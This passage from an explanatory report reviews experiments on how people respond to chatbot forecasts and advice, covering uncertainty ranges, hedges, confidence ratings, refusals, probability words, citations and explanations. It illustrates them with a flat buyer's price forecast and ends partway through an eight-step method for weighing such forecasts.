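Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, also found that the width of a range made little difference. Their five experiments, with 5,780 people, used statements of fact, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain or of tigers in India. In one experiment, some readers saw an unemployment figure with its real range, and others saw a range half or twice as wide. The width did not change how uncertain readers thought the figure was.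 Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that without context, readers may not be able to tell whether a range is wide or narrow.

In those experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and hardly changed trust in the source. A sentence saying that the figure could be higher or lower cut trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. The researchers also had 1,531 readers on the BBC News website rate a story reporting that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Those who also read "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it as much as other readers did.

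Ranges slightly reduced trust in one set of studies but made people follow advice more in the other. Readers may expect an official count to be exact, so a range disappoints them, but they don't expect a football forecast to be exact. The readers in the trust studies also had no estimate of their own that a range could rule out, and they rated their trust without having to act on it. In both sets of studies, a numerical range did little to make people cautious.

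### What a test with chatbots would need

Whether a chatbot's range leads to over-trust can only be inferred from these other kinds of advice, because the experiments described earlier that used chatbots or numbers labelled as AI did not isolate the effect of a range. Schoenegger and colleagues' careful assistant gave ranges, but its forecasts also differed from those of the comparison assistant.

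A direct test would be a judge-advisor experiment on real forecasts, with a chatbot as the adviser. Researchers would show all participants the same best guess, randomly assigning them to see it alone, with the range the chatbot wrote, or with a corrected range. If the chatbot's range raised the weight of advice and the corrected one did not, the range's narrowness would explain the increase. To tell whether any added weight was too much, the researchers would also have to measure the chatbot's coverage and compare its errors with the participants' errors.

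The test would have to be large. In the Covid-19 study, a difference of 0.04 in the weight of advice was clear with 3,370 people. In the football study, a difference of 0.02 was not clear even though 1,166 people each revised forecasts for up to 12 games. Liu and Sinchaisri's game would suit such a test, but they had only 69 players. The weight those players gave to a human expert could have been anywhere from 0.37 to 0.71, an estimate far too imprecise to detect the effect of a range.

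Such a test should also ask people for their own ranges, or let them decide how much money to keep in reserve. The flat buyer's own forecast is 2% and the chatbot's is 6%, so a change of 0.04 in the weight of advice moves her best guess by only 0.16 of a percentage point. A lower limit that is too high could do more damage. If she takes 4% as the worst that can reasonably happen, she may borrow as though prices could not stagnate or fall, when a range of the right width might have included both.

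## What hedges, confidence ratings and refusals do

A chatbot can signal doubt without giving a range. It might tell the flat buyer "I'm not sure, but prices may rise by about 6%", attach a confidence rating, or decline to forecast. Hedges and warnings often make people follow a chatbot less, but seldom help them tell its good answers from its bad ones. The evidence comes from medical questions, logic problems, a puzzle and one estimation task, not from forecasts.

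### Dropping the wrong answers

A signal of doubt is useful only if it leads people to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, half of them correctly, and people who reject an answer choose the opposite one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Right answers followed (of 50) | Wrong answers followed (of 50) | Total followed | Final answers correct |
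|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Hedge that makes people doubt everything | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Hedge that makes people doubt the errors | 38 | 22 | 60 | 66 |

The blanket hedge cuts agreement by a quarter but leaves accuracy unchanged, because people reject ten more wrong answers and ten more right ones. If the chatbot had been right on 80 of the 100 questions, the same hedge would have lowered the number of correct final answers from 68 to 56. Experimenters often make the chatbot wrong half the time so that they can study errors, which can make a blanket hedge look harmless.

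For numerical forecasts, the equivalent test is whether people give less weight to forecasts with larger errors. Suppose the flat buyer's own estimates are typically off by 4 percentage points, while the chatbot's are typically off by 3 when it sounds sure and by 8 when it hedges, and its errors are unrelated to hers. The formula for the warranted weight gives 0.64 for its unhedged forecasts and 0.2 for its hedged ones. If it hedges half the time, her typical error would be about 3.0 points using those two weights, 3.3 using the best single weight, and 4 ignoring the chatbot.

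If a chatbot hedges at random, its hedged forecasts deserve the same weight as its other forecasts. Giving them less weight would then help a user only if she already over-trusted the chatbot.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedged answers from a language model in 2024, and two later papers describe the results differently. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while an impersonal phrase such as "there is an uncertainty, but" had less effect. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) say in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that the hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Both accounts can be right only if people also rejected correct answers, as they do with the blanket hedge in the table.

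Poelitz and colleagues tested more directly whether hedges help people spot errors. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose one and placed it, out of the person's sight. The 210 participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and whether they would accept the move. It had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers varied what participants saw. The last column of the table combines the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves, counting it as correct to accept a right move or not accept a wrong one.

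| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Moves judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% | 68% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |

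People judged moves much better when the researchers, who knew the answers, hedged only the wrong ones. They then did about as well as people who could see the board. A real chatbot has no answer key, so for the last row the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and hedged the move when the model spread the probability over many pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, hardly more than the 64% among all moves.

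These poorly placed hedges were no better than none. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, down from 87%. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves without a hedge (62%, up from 56%). That rise could be due to chance, but occasional hedges may make a chatbot's unhedged answers seem safer than they are.

The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that people judge answers better when the wording matches a model's internal confidence. In the puzzle, that confidence was itself a poor guide to whether the answer was right. This problem may be smaller for forecasts, since all the models Qin and Andriushchenko tested gave somewhat wider ranges when they were more likely to be wrong.

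Models also seldom express uncertainty unprompted. Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions to three models and found that GPT-4.1 responded with a clarifying question to 3.5% of them and GPT-5 to 16.7%, although both often chose the wrong piece.

### Percentages, labels and sentences

Warren and colleagues compared several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence in an answer. Some participants saw a label reading high or low confidence, either in plain text below the answer or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage, either 85% or 30%. Another group saw icons for the chatbot's sources and a sentence expressing confidence ("Plant experts agree") or doubt. The remaining participants saw the icons alone or no signal.

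The level of confidence made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. Across the four formats, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. At first, people trusted plain labels slightly more than percentages, but most differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show whether accurate confidence levels would help people spot errors. It also measured what people thought of an answer, not whether they followed it. When people learned whether the answer was right, those who had seen a high confidence level lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low one.

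One reason ratings have little effect may be that people disagree about what they mean. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely the answer matched its source. One user thought that a very confident chatbot must already have checked its answer, so she did not need to.

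Confidence ratings are even more ambiguous for numerical forecasts. The chance that prices in the buyer's city will rise by exactly 6% is close to zero, so "85% confident" has no clear meaning unless the chatbot also gives a range.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A single rating also doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether pointing out the doubtful parts helps people. In their experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was right on four of them. Participants could click on links in the model's answers or search the web before deciding.

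The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score on each. A third saw the answer with a red tint on the words the model had given a low probability when writing them. The control group saw no scores.

| Where the doubt appeared | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap in points |
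|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 31 |

None of the scores widened the gap between right and wrong answers, and the narrower gap for whole-answer scores could be chance. The groups' final answers were about equally accurate, at 62% to 66%. Tinting the doubtful words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%. Perhaps an answer with little or no tint on most words looked more reliable than an unmarked one, but the experiment didn't test this.

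People shown a diagram with a score on each argument checked the answer less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so people were replacing an independent check with the model's rating of its own work, which is close to automation bias in the narrow sense. Their answers were no more accurate than the control group's, although they were less confident in them (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25).

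### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the experiment closest to numerical forecasting among these. It asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate from photographs the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). People answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for a correct choice or for an estimate within 10% of the true count.

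The researchers controlled how good the advice was. On the logic questions, it was right half the time. For the jars, it came at five levels, from far too low to far too high. They also gave different groups different versions of it:

- The control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation.
- A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".
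- In a third group's version, red highlighting marked the words that the model had been less certain of when it generated the text.
- The last group saw an explanation without the final answer, and had to work it out. For the jars, this meant doing the last step of the calculation.

The table shows how often people followed advice that was better than their first answer and advice that was not. People followed the advice if they switched to the chatbot's choice on the logic questions, or moved more than halfway towards its number for the jars.

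| Version of the advice | Logic: followed better advice | Logic: followed other advice | Jars: followed better advice | Jars: followed other advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

Bo and colleagues' ratio for appropriate reliance clearly improved only with the disclaimer on the logic questions, where it rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Withholding the answer and highlighting also made people follow less bad advice on those questions, but people seem to have followed less good advice too.

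Even the disclaimer's success is weak evidence. The researchers compared each of three versions with the control four times, once on the logic questions and once under each of three definitions of following for the jars. With twelve comparisons, one result this strong could easily be luck.

None of the versions clearly improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. People who had to work out the final number followed good and bad advice equally often. Relative to their time on the first estimate, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. Across all the groups, a fifth of the estimates did not move towards the chatbot's number at all and a third moved almost all the way. The disclaimer lowered the weight people gave the advice, but on this task it didn't help them choose when to follow it.

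People's estimates missed by an average of 46% before the advice and 47% after it. If they had always kept the closer of the two numbers, the average miss would have been 29%. They over-trusted some numbers and under-trusted others, so a general warning could not correct both errors. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly, so it did not help them notice their mistakes.

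Later results for similar signals are no more encouraging. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, a small warning icon had no effect by itself, and in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, tinted words raised agreement. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. Participants who saw the disclaimer in this experiment saw it only four times.

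### When the chatbot declines

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how refusals affect people's response to later advice. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose, and let them revise each one after hearing from an AI adviser. For some, the adviser responded to two of the middle four decisions with "No advice available". The instructions had told these people that it would give advice only when its input was judged beneficial. The others got advice every time.

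The effect of the adviser's refusals on the last two decisions depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The 115 who rated themselves highest changed 53% of their decisions to match the advice if the adviser had sometimes declined to answer, compared with 38% if it had always answered. The other participants changed 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The refusals seem to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of advice. Experts who got advice every time became less willing to take it as the experiment went on, even though it was always sound, while those who sometimes got none stayed receptive and reported less mental effort. This second group was not noticeably more confident in the adviser's recommendations, so they probably did not take the refusals as a sign that it knew its limits.

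The researchers chose at random which decisions the adviser would skip, so the refusals carried no information about its accuracy. Because its advice was always sound, people who took more of it made better decisions. If the adviser were often wrong, the same willingness to take its advice could increase over-trust. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusals help people tell good advice from bad.

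Refusals might also help people keep saying "I don't know". In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants largely stopped saying this when an AI offered an answer.

### What "likely" means

Many hedges are probability words such as "likely" and "unlikely", which can mislead if the chatbot uses them for different probabilities than the reader assumes. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a reader assumes about 65%.

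In an early version of their research, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal had GPT-4 and other models of the time put a percentage on 17 words and phrases used in short passages, then compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median answer differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". It matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The survey's median was 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely", according to the figures in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

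GPT-4 had trouble choosing words to fit evidence. Tang and colleagues gave it sets of sample measurements, such as 20 heights, and asked it to pick the phrase that best described how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. It did better than random guessing but often chose the same phrase even when the odds had changed.

Newer models interpret these words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what percentage each of 11 words or phrases stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers for the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and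 37% among people. People also disagree with one another about that word. Some take it to mean almost no chance, and others about 50%.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a percentage, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what percentage that word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was 4.5 points from the first on average. Four of the smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

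Models tend to attach higher numbers to these words than people do, so people will usually hear a lower chance than intended. If the chatbot uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance of a fall in prices and the flat buyer hears 20%, she will prepare for a fall less than she should. But if it uses "likely" for an 80% chance of a rise and she hears 65%, the misunderstanding could protect her, since chatbots' stated confidence is often too high.

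In these tests, models defined words, but they may use those words differently in a forecast. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher percentage when it described a statement they rated as true. The buyer can avoid having to translate words into numbers by asking for a percentage, but that percentage may be too high.

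## What stated sources and explanations do

Suppose the flat buyer's chatbot had put a link after its 6% forecast. She could open it and check the figures behind the forecast, or leave it unopened but take it as a sign that the chatbot had worked carefully. If the link led to a bank's 6% forecast, she would learn from opening it that the chatbot had repeated someone else's number and that the bank's record is the one to look up.

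Researchers have tested whether people open links and whether unopened links raise trust, but they used questions that already have answers, not forecasts. Sources helped a little, although most people ignored them. Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot answered.

### Sources and explanations on hard factual questions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included a paragraph of explanation, and whether it included three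 links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. People could open the links but had agreed not to search the web, and they were not told whether an answer was right before the next question.

The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong replies.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers correct |
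|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. These sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when the answer had neither sources nor an explanation).

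Sources alone gave the best results partly because Theta was so inaccurate. If people agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of answers right with explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. By the same calculation, sources alone would be best only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

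The questions were also unusually hard. Kim and colleagues piloted 32 questions with 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so most people's hunches favored the wrong one, and Theta's wrong answers matched those hunches. This is probably why people agreed more often with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones (78.2% against 67.2%). The researchers didn't ask participants for their own answers before showing Theta's, so many who "followed" a wrong answer may have already believed it.

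The 78.2% figure therefore doesn't reliably show how often people accept wrong answers on subjects they know something about. The comparison between kinds of reply is more reliable, because the researchers assigned them to questions at random. But the experiment didn't cover people whose hunches are good, such as a buyer who has followed local prices for years, and links might help them either more or less.

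### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the replies that contradicted themselves and 83.3% of the other wrong replies with explanations. The contradictions were accidental and occurred on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

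About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own figures refuted. People agreed with 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradiction seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

Forecasts can contradict themselves in the same way. If a chatbot predicts a 6% rise and adds that a £300,000 flat will be worth £330,000, the two figures conflict, because a 6% rise would make it £318,000. A reader who notices this has good reason to doubt the forecast. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were consistent.

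### How often people open the links

In the same experiment, people opened at least one link for 26% of the replies that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to open links, which could explain the difference. Most answers from people who opened a link in these cases were still wrong, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

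People open sources less often outside experiments. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026) counted clicks on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries, using a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. Shi, Gu and Zhu (*AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 2026) used ten months of American households' desktop browsing to measure how often a ChatGPT session led to a visit to another website. Ouyang and Narechania (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026) recorded 12 students as they judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) counts clicks in Asta, a tool that finds scientific papers.

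| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues, March 2025 | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary that led to a cited source | About 1% |
| Shi and colleagues, October 2024 to July 2025 | ChatGPT sessions that led to another website | 5.4% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT, the most-used links of the nine | Clicks on references | About 12% |
| *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* | Paper-finding reports in which the user clicked a link | At least 15% |
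| Kim and colleagues | Replies with links in which the person opened one | 26% |

The two lowest figures understate how often people open a link they are shown. Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, so they show no links. For the Google summaries, the researchers matched clicks to at most three sources, and they collected the summaries in April, after the searches. Still, 74% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during the period, compared with 10% of those that used Google.

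People check more when the question seems to require it, as they did with the medical questions in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment and the health claims in Liao and Sundar's. Someone about to take out a large loan might well open more links than the table suggests.

### Trusting links without opening them

If most people don't open links, links may affect trust mainly by being there. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had people read a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when there were citations, even random ones, which are no evidence that an answer was prepared carefully. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because checking lowered their trust or because doubt had led them to check.

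Even real citations may be a weak sign of accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots told to cite any sources they used, and there was no clear link between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but was the third most accurate, at 93.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited sources second most often, in 97.8% of answers, but was fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%. Six chatbots are too few to reveal anything but a very strong link, and the comparison doesn't show whether a given chatbot is more accurate when it cites sources.

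### Explaining a verdict or explaining the doubt

Chatbots could also use explanations to show where they might be wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, people saw an AI system's true-or-false verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and boxes they could click to read the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict, which was wrong half the time, or do more research.

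One group read an explanation of why the system had reached its verdict. Another read about the agreements and conflicts in the documents that had raised or lowered the system's certainty. The control group read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
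| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. Explaining the uncertainty made people no better at rejecting wrong verdicts than explaining the verdict did. Both kinds of explanation led people to read less of the evidence, apparently without harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. People used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy.

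People in all three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than Kim and colleagues' participants did, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The documents were on the same page, so people didn't have to follow a link. But the experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much they helped. Rejecting a verdict was also easier, because choosing "do more research" didn't commit anyone to the opposite answer.

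The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, so some participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were. One wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", though they couldn't see who the sources were. Statistics presented alongside a forecast could make it seem more credible in the same way.

### More detailed advice

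A chatbot can also show the separate judgements behind its conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (November 2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and was right about 75% of the cars that the researchers had selected. The task was to judge current prices, not to forecast them.

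Everyone saw an overall verdict. Some also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on specifications such as mileage. Half the people in each group also got written explanations. The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
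| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The most detailed version raised the share of correct decisions by 5 points, but people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed about 10 points more of the right advice and 8 points more of the wrong advice. They made more correct decisions because three quarters of the advice was right.

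Anyone who followed every verdict would have scored 75%, so even the people with the most detail trusted the advice too little overall. The extra detail reduced this under-trust, as ranges did in Gaertig and Simmons's sports forecasts.

Showing people that the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications matched raised the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75%. Showing conflicting verdicts had almost no effect. Matching verdicts deserved no extra trust, because the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

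### What a citation can support in a forecast

Sources are most useful for figures that already exist. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, showed people statements about visits to an online shop, and some could also see the steps behind each figure. In the second of two experiments, each with 90 people, four of the ten statements were wrong. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate), people who saw the steps rated right statements at 2.79 and wrong ones at −2.17. People who saw only the statements rated right ones at 1.11 and wrong ones at 1.63.

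The software marked the wrong figures in red, so people didn't have to find the errors themselves. It could do this because the shop's records contained the true figures. A forecast can't be checked this way when it is made, because the outcome hasn't been recorded yet.

The flat buyer's chatbot might write that prices in her city have risen by an average of 7.3% a year over the past five years, that mortgage rates should fall, and that price growth will slow to about 6% next year. It might end with a link to the city's official price index.

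| Part of the answer | What the price index supports |
|---|---|
| Prices rose by an average of 7.3% a year | All of it, and she can redo the sum |
| The past five years are the right period to use | Nothing, because the model chose the period |
| Mortgage rates will fall | Nothing, because this is another forecast and needs its own source |
| Growth will slow by 1.3 points | Nothing, because the model added this |
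| Prices will rise by 6% next year | Only that such a rise would be ordinary, since yearly rises ran from 2.1% to 11.2% |

The base rate, meaning how fast prices usually rise, depends on the period chosen, even though it looks like the solid part of the answer. Suppose the index goes back ten years and prices rose by an average of only 0.7% a year in the first five. The ten-year average is then 4%, halfway between the buyer's 2% and the chatbot's 6%. The chatbot quoted the index correctly, so the buyer would discover the problem only by reading beyond the cited figure.

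Confirming the past figures also does little to make the forecast more reliable. Suppose the buyer's forecasts and the chatbot's both typically miss by 4 percentage points, with unrelated errors, so the chatbot's should get a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that misquoted figures cause 1 point of the chatbot's typical error. Unrelated errors add up as squares, so misquoting accounts for 1 of the chatbot's average squared error of 16, and the other 15 comes from its judgement and from events nobody foresaw. If she opens the link and finds every figure correct, the chatbot's typical error falls only from 4 points to about 3.9, and the weight its forecast should get rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The check is much more useful when it exposes a blunder, such as national figures in place of her city's.

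If the chatbot links to a bank's forecast as the source of its 6%, she can judge how much weight the number deserves from the bank's past forecasts, which may be easy to find. The link can also stop her from counting one forecast several times. Say the bank's forecasts typically miss by 3 points and hers by 4, again with unrelated errors. The bank's 6% then deserves a weight of 0.64, which would move her from 2% to about 4.6%. If she hears 6% from the chatbot, an estate agent and a newspaper, and doesn't know that all three are quoting the bank, she may treat them as three independent forecasts. She would then give their average a weight of 0.84 and move to 5.4%. The used-car experiment suggests that people find this kind of agreement persuasive.

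A chatbot that cites recent news has up-to-date information, but its forecast may be no more accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news improved some of their forecasts and made others worse, partly because the models relied too heavily on rumours and the latest events.

No published experiment appears to have tested how sources affect the weight people give a chatbot's forecast. Researchers could show people the same forecast with no link, a link to past figures, a link to the forecast it repeats, or an irrelevant link. If the irrelevant link increased the weight people gave the forecast as much as the other links did, people would be responding to the presence of a link rather than its content.

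## How to decide what weight to give a chatbot's forecast

No published experiment appears to have tested a complete method for weighing a chatbot's forecast. The eight steps below draw on separate findings about people, chatbots and forecasting bots, and some are based only on reasoning. They suit a decision as large as the flat buyer's loan. For smaller decisions, averaging the chatbot's figure with your own is usually enough.

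1. Write down your own estimate before you ask.
2. Fix exactly what result would count as right.
3. Ask the chatbot for the base rate and for the date of its latest information.
4. Ask again in several fresh conversations and note how far the answers spread.
5. Find an independent forecast, such as a market price or an official projection.
6. Estimate the typical error of each forecast, including your own.
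7. Combine the forecasts, giving more weight to those with smaller errors.
8. Record every number and score them when the result is known.

### Before asking

An estimate written after seeing the chatbot's forecast may mostly reflect that forecast. The advice to write an estimate first rests on reasoning, because judge-advisor experiments, in which every participant writes one first, can't show whether doing so helps. Writing first may even hurt people who then cling to their initial estimate, which is a good reason to calculate the weight given to the chatbot's forecast instead of judging it by feel.

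A buyer with no view of her own can use past growth as her estimate. In the earlier example, where a city's prices rose by an average of 7.3% a year over five years, that estimate would typically be off by nearly 4 percentage points.

Two forecasts can seem to disagree because they measure different things. Suppose prices stay flat this year and then rise steadily by 6% between this December and next. The average price next year will be only about 3% above this year's average, so a chatbot that forecasts 6% and a buyer who expects 3% could both be right. To compare the two forecasts, the buyer should choose one published index, one area and one pair of dates, and decide whether to subtract inflation.

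The evidence for this step is anecdotal. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers Spring 2026* collects comments from 37 people who entered bots in Metaculus's spring survey. One lost 90 points because their bot did not know to assume that an event had not yet happened. The same person found that the bot's supposedly separate forecasters had all made the same wrong assumption about a question's terms.

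### Questioning the chatbot

Old information can ruin a forecast. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used live prediction markets to test a system they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On the 64 questions that closed within two weeks, its Brier score was 0.10 with web search and 0.36 without, which is worse than always answering 50%. The flat buyer should ask which month's price figures the chatbot used. If it can't name a month, or the month is long past, she should tell it to search the web, then ask again.

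The evidence is mixed on whether calculating base rates improves bots' forecasts. According to Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of what works in forecasting bots, 40% of the top 15 bots in an autumn 2025 survey calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of prize winners. In Metaculus's next survey, after the spring 2026 tournament, the practice was unrelated to bots' scores. Asking for the base rate is still worthwhile because the buyer can check it.

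Repeating the question in fresh conversations keeps the chatbot's earlier answer from influencing the new ones. Alur and colleagues found that the average of ten forecasts from their system scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast (lower is better), and most of the gain came from the first five. The median did as well as the average. Asking a language model to pick the best of the ten hardly helped, so the buyer is better off averaging the forecasts herself.

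A simple identity shows how much averaging can gain. For any set of forecasts of the same thing,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

Suppose a chatbot gives forecasts of 5%, 6%, 6%, 6% and 7% in five conversations. Their average squared distance from the mean of 6% is 0.4. If a single answer typically misses by 3 points, its average squared error is 9, and averaging the five answers lowers that to 8.6, a typical miss of 2.9. Averaging helps so little because the answers are so close together. A wide spread is a sign that any single answer is unreliable, but a chatbot can also give consistent answers that are wrong.

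Asking for several estimates in one reply is quicker, but it doesn't always remove bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single estimates with sets of five on problems with a calculable answer. The table shows how far off each of four models was on average, in percentage points.

| What the models gave | Updating a probability after new evidence | Combining the rates of two groups |
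|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Five estimates, each with a weight | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| The arithmetic, step by step | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Five estimates nearly eliminated the error on one kind of problem and increased it on the other. In a separate test, asking for five weighted estimates made the small model Qwen3 much less likely to shift its answers towards an irrelevant random number, but made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b somewhat more likely to do so. These were judgement problems, not forecasts, but five numbers in one reply are never independent, because the model generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones.

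### Looking for an independent forecast

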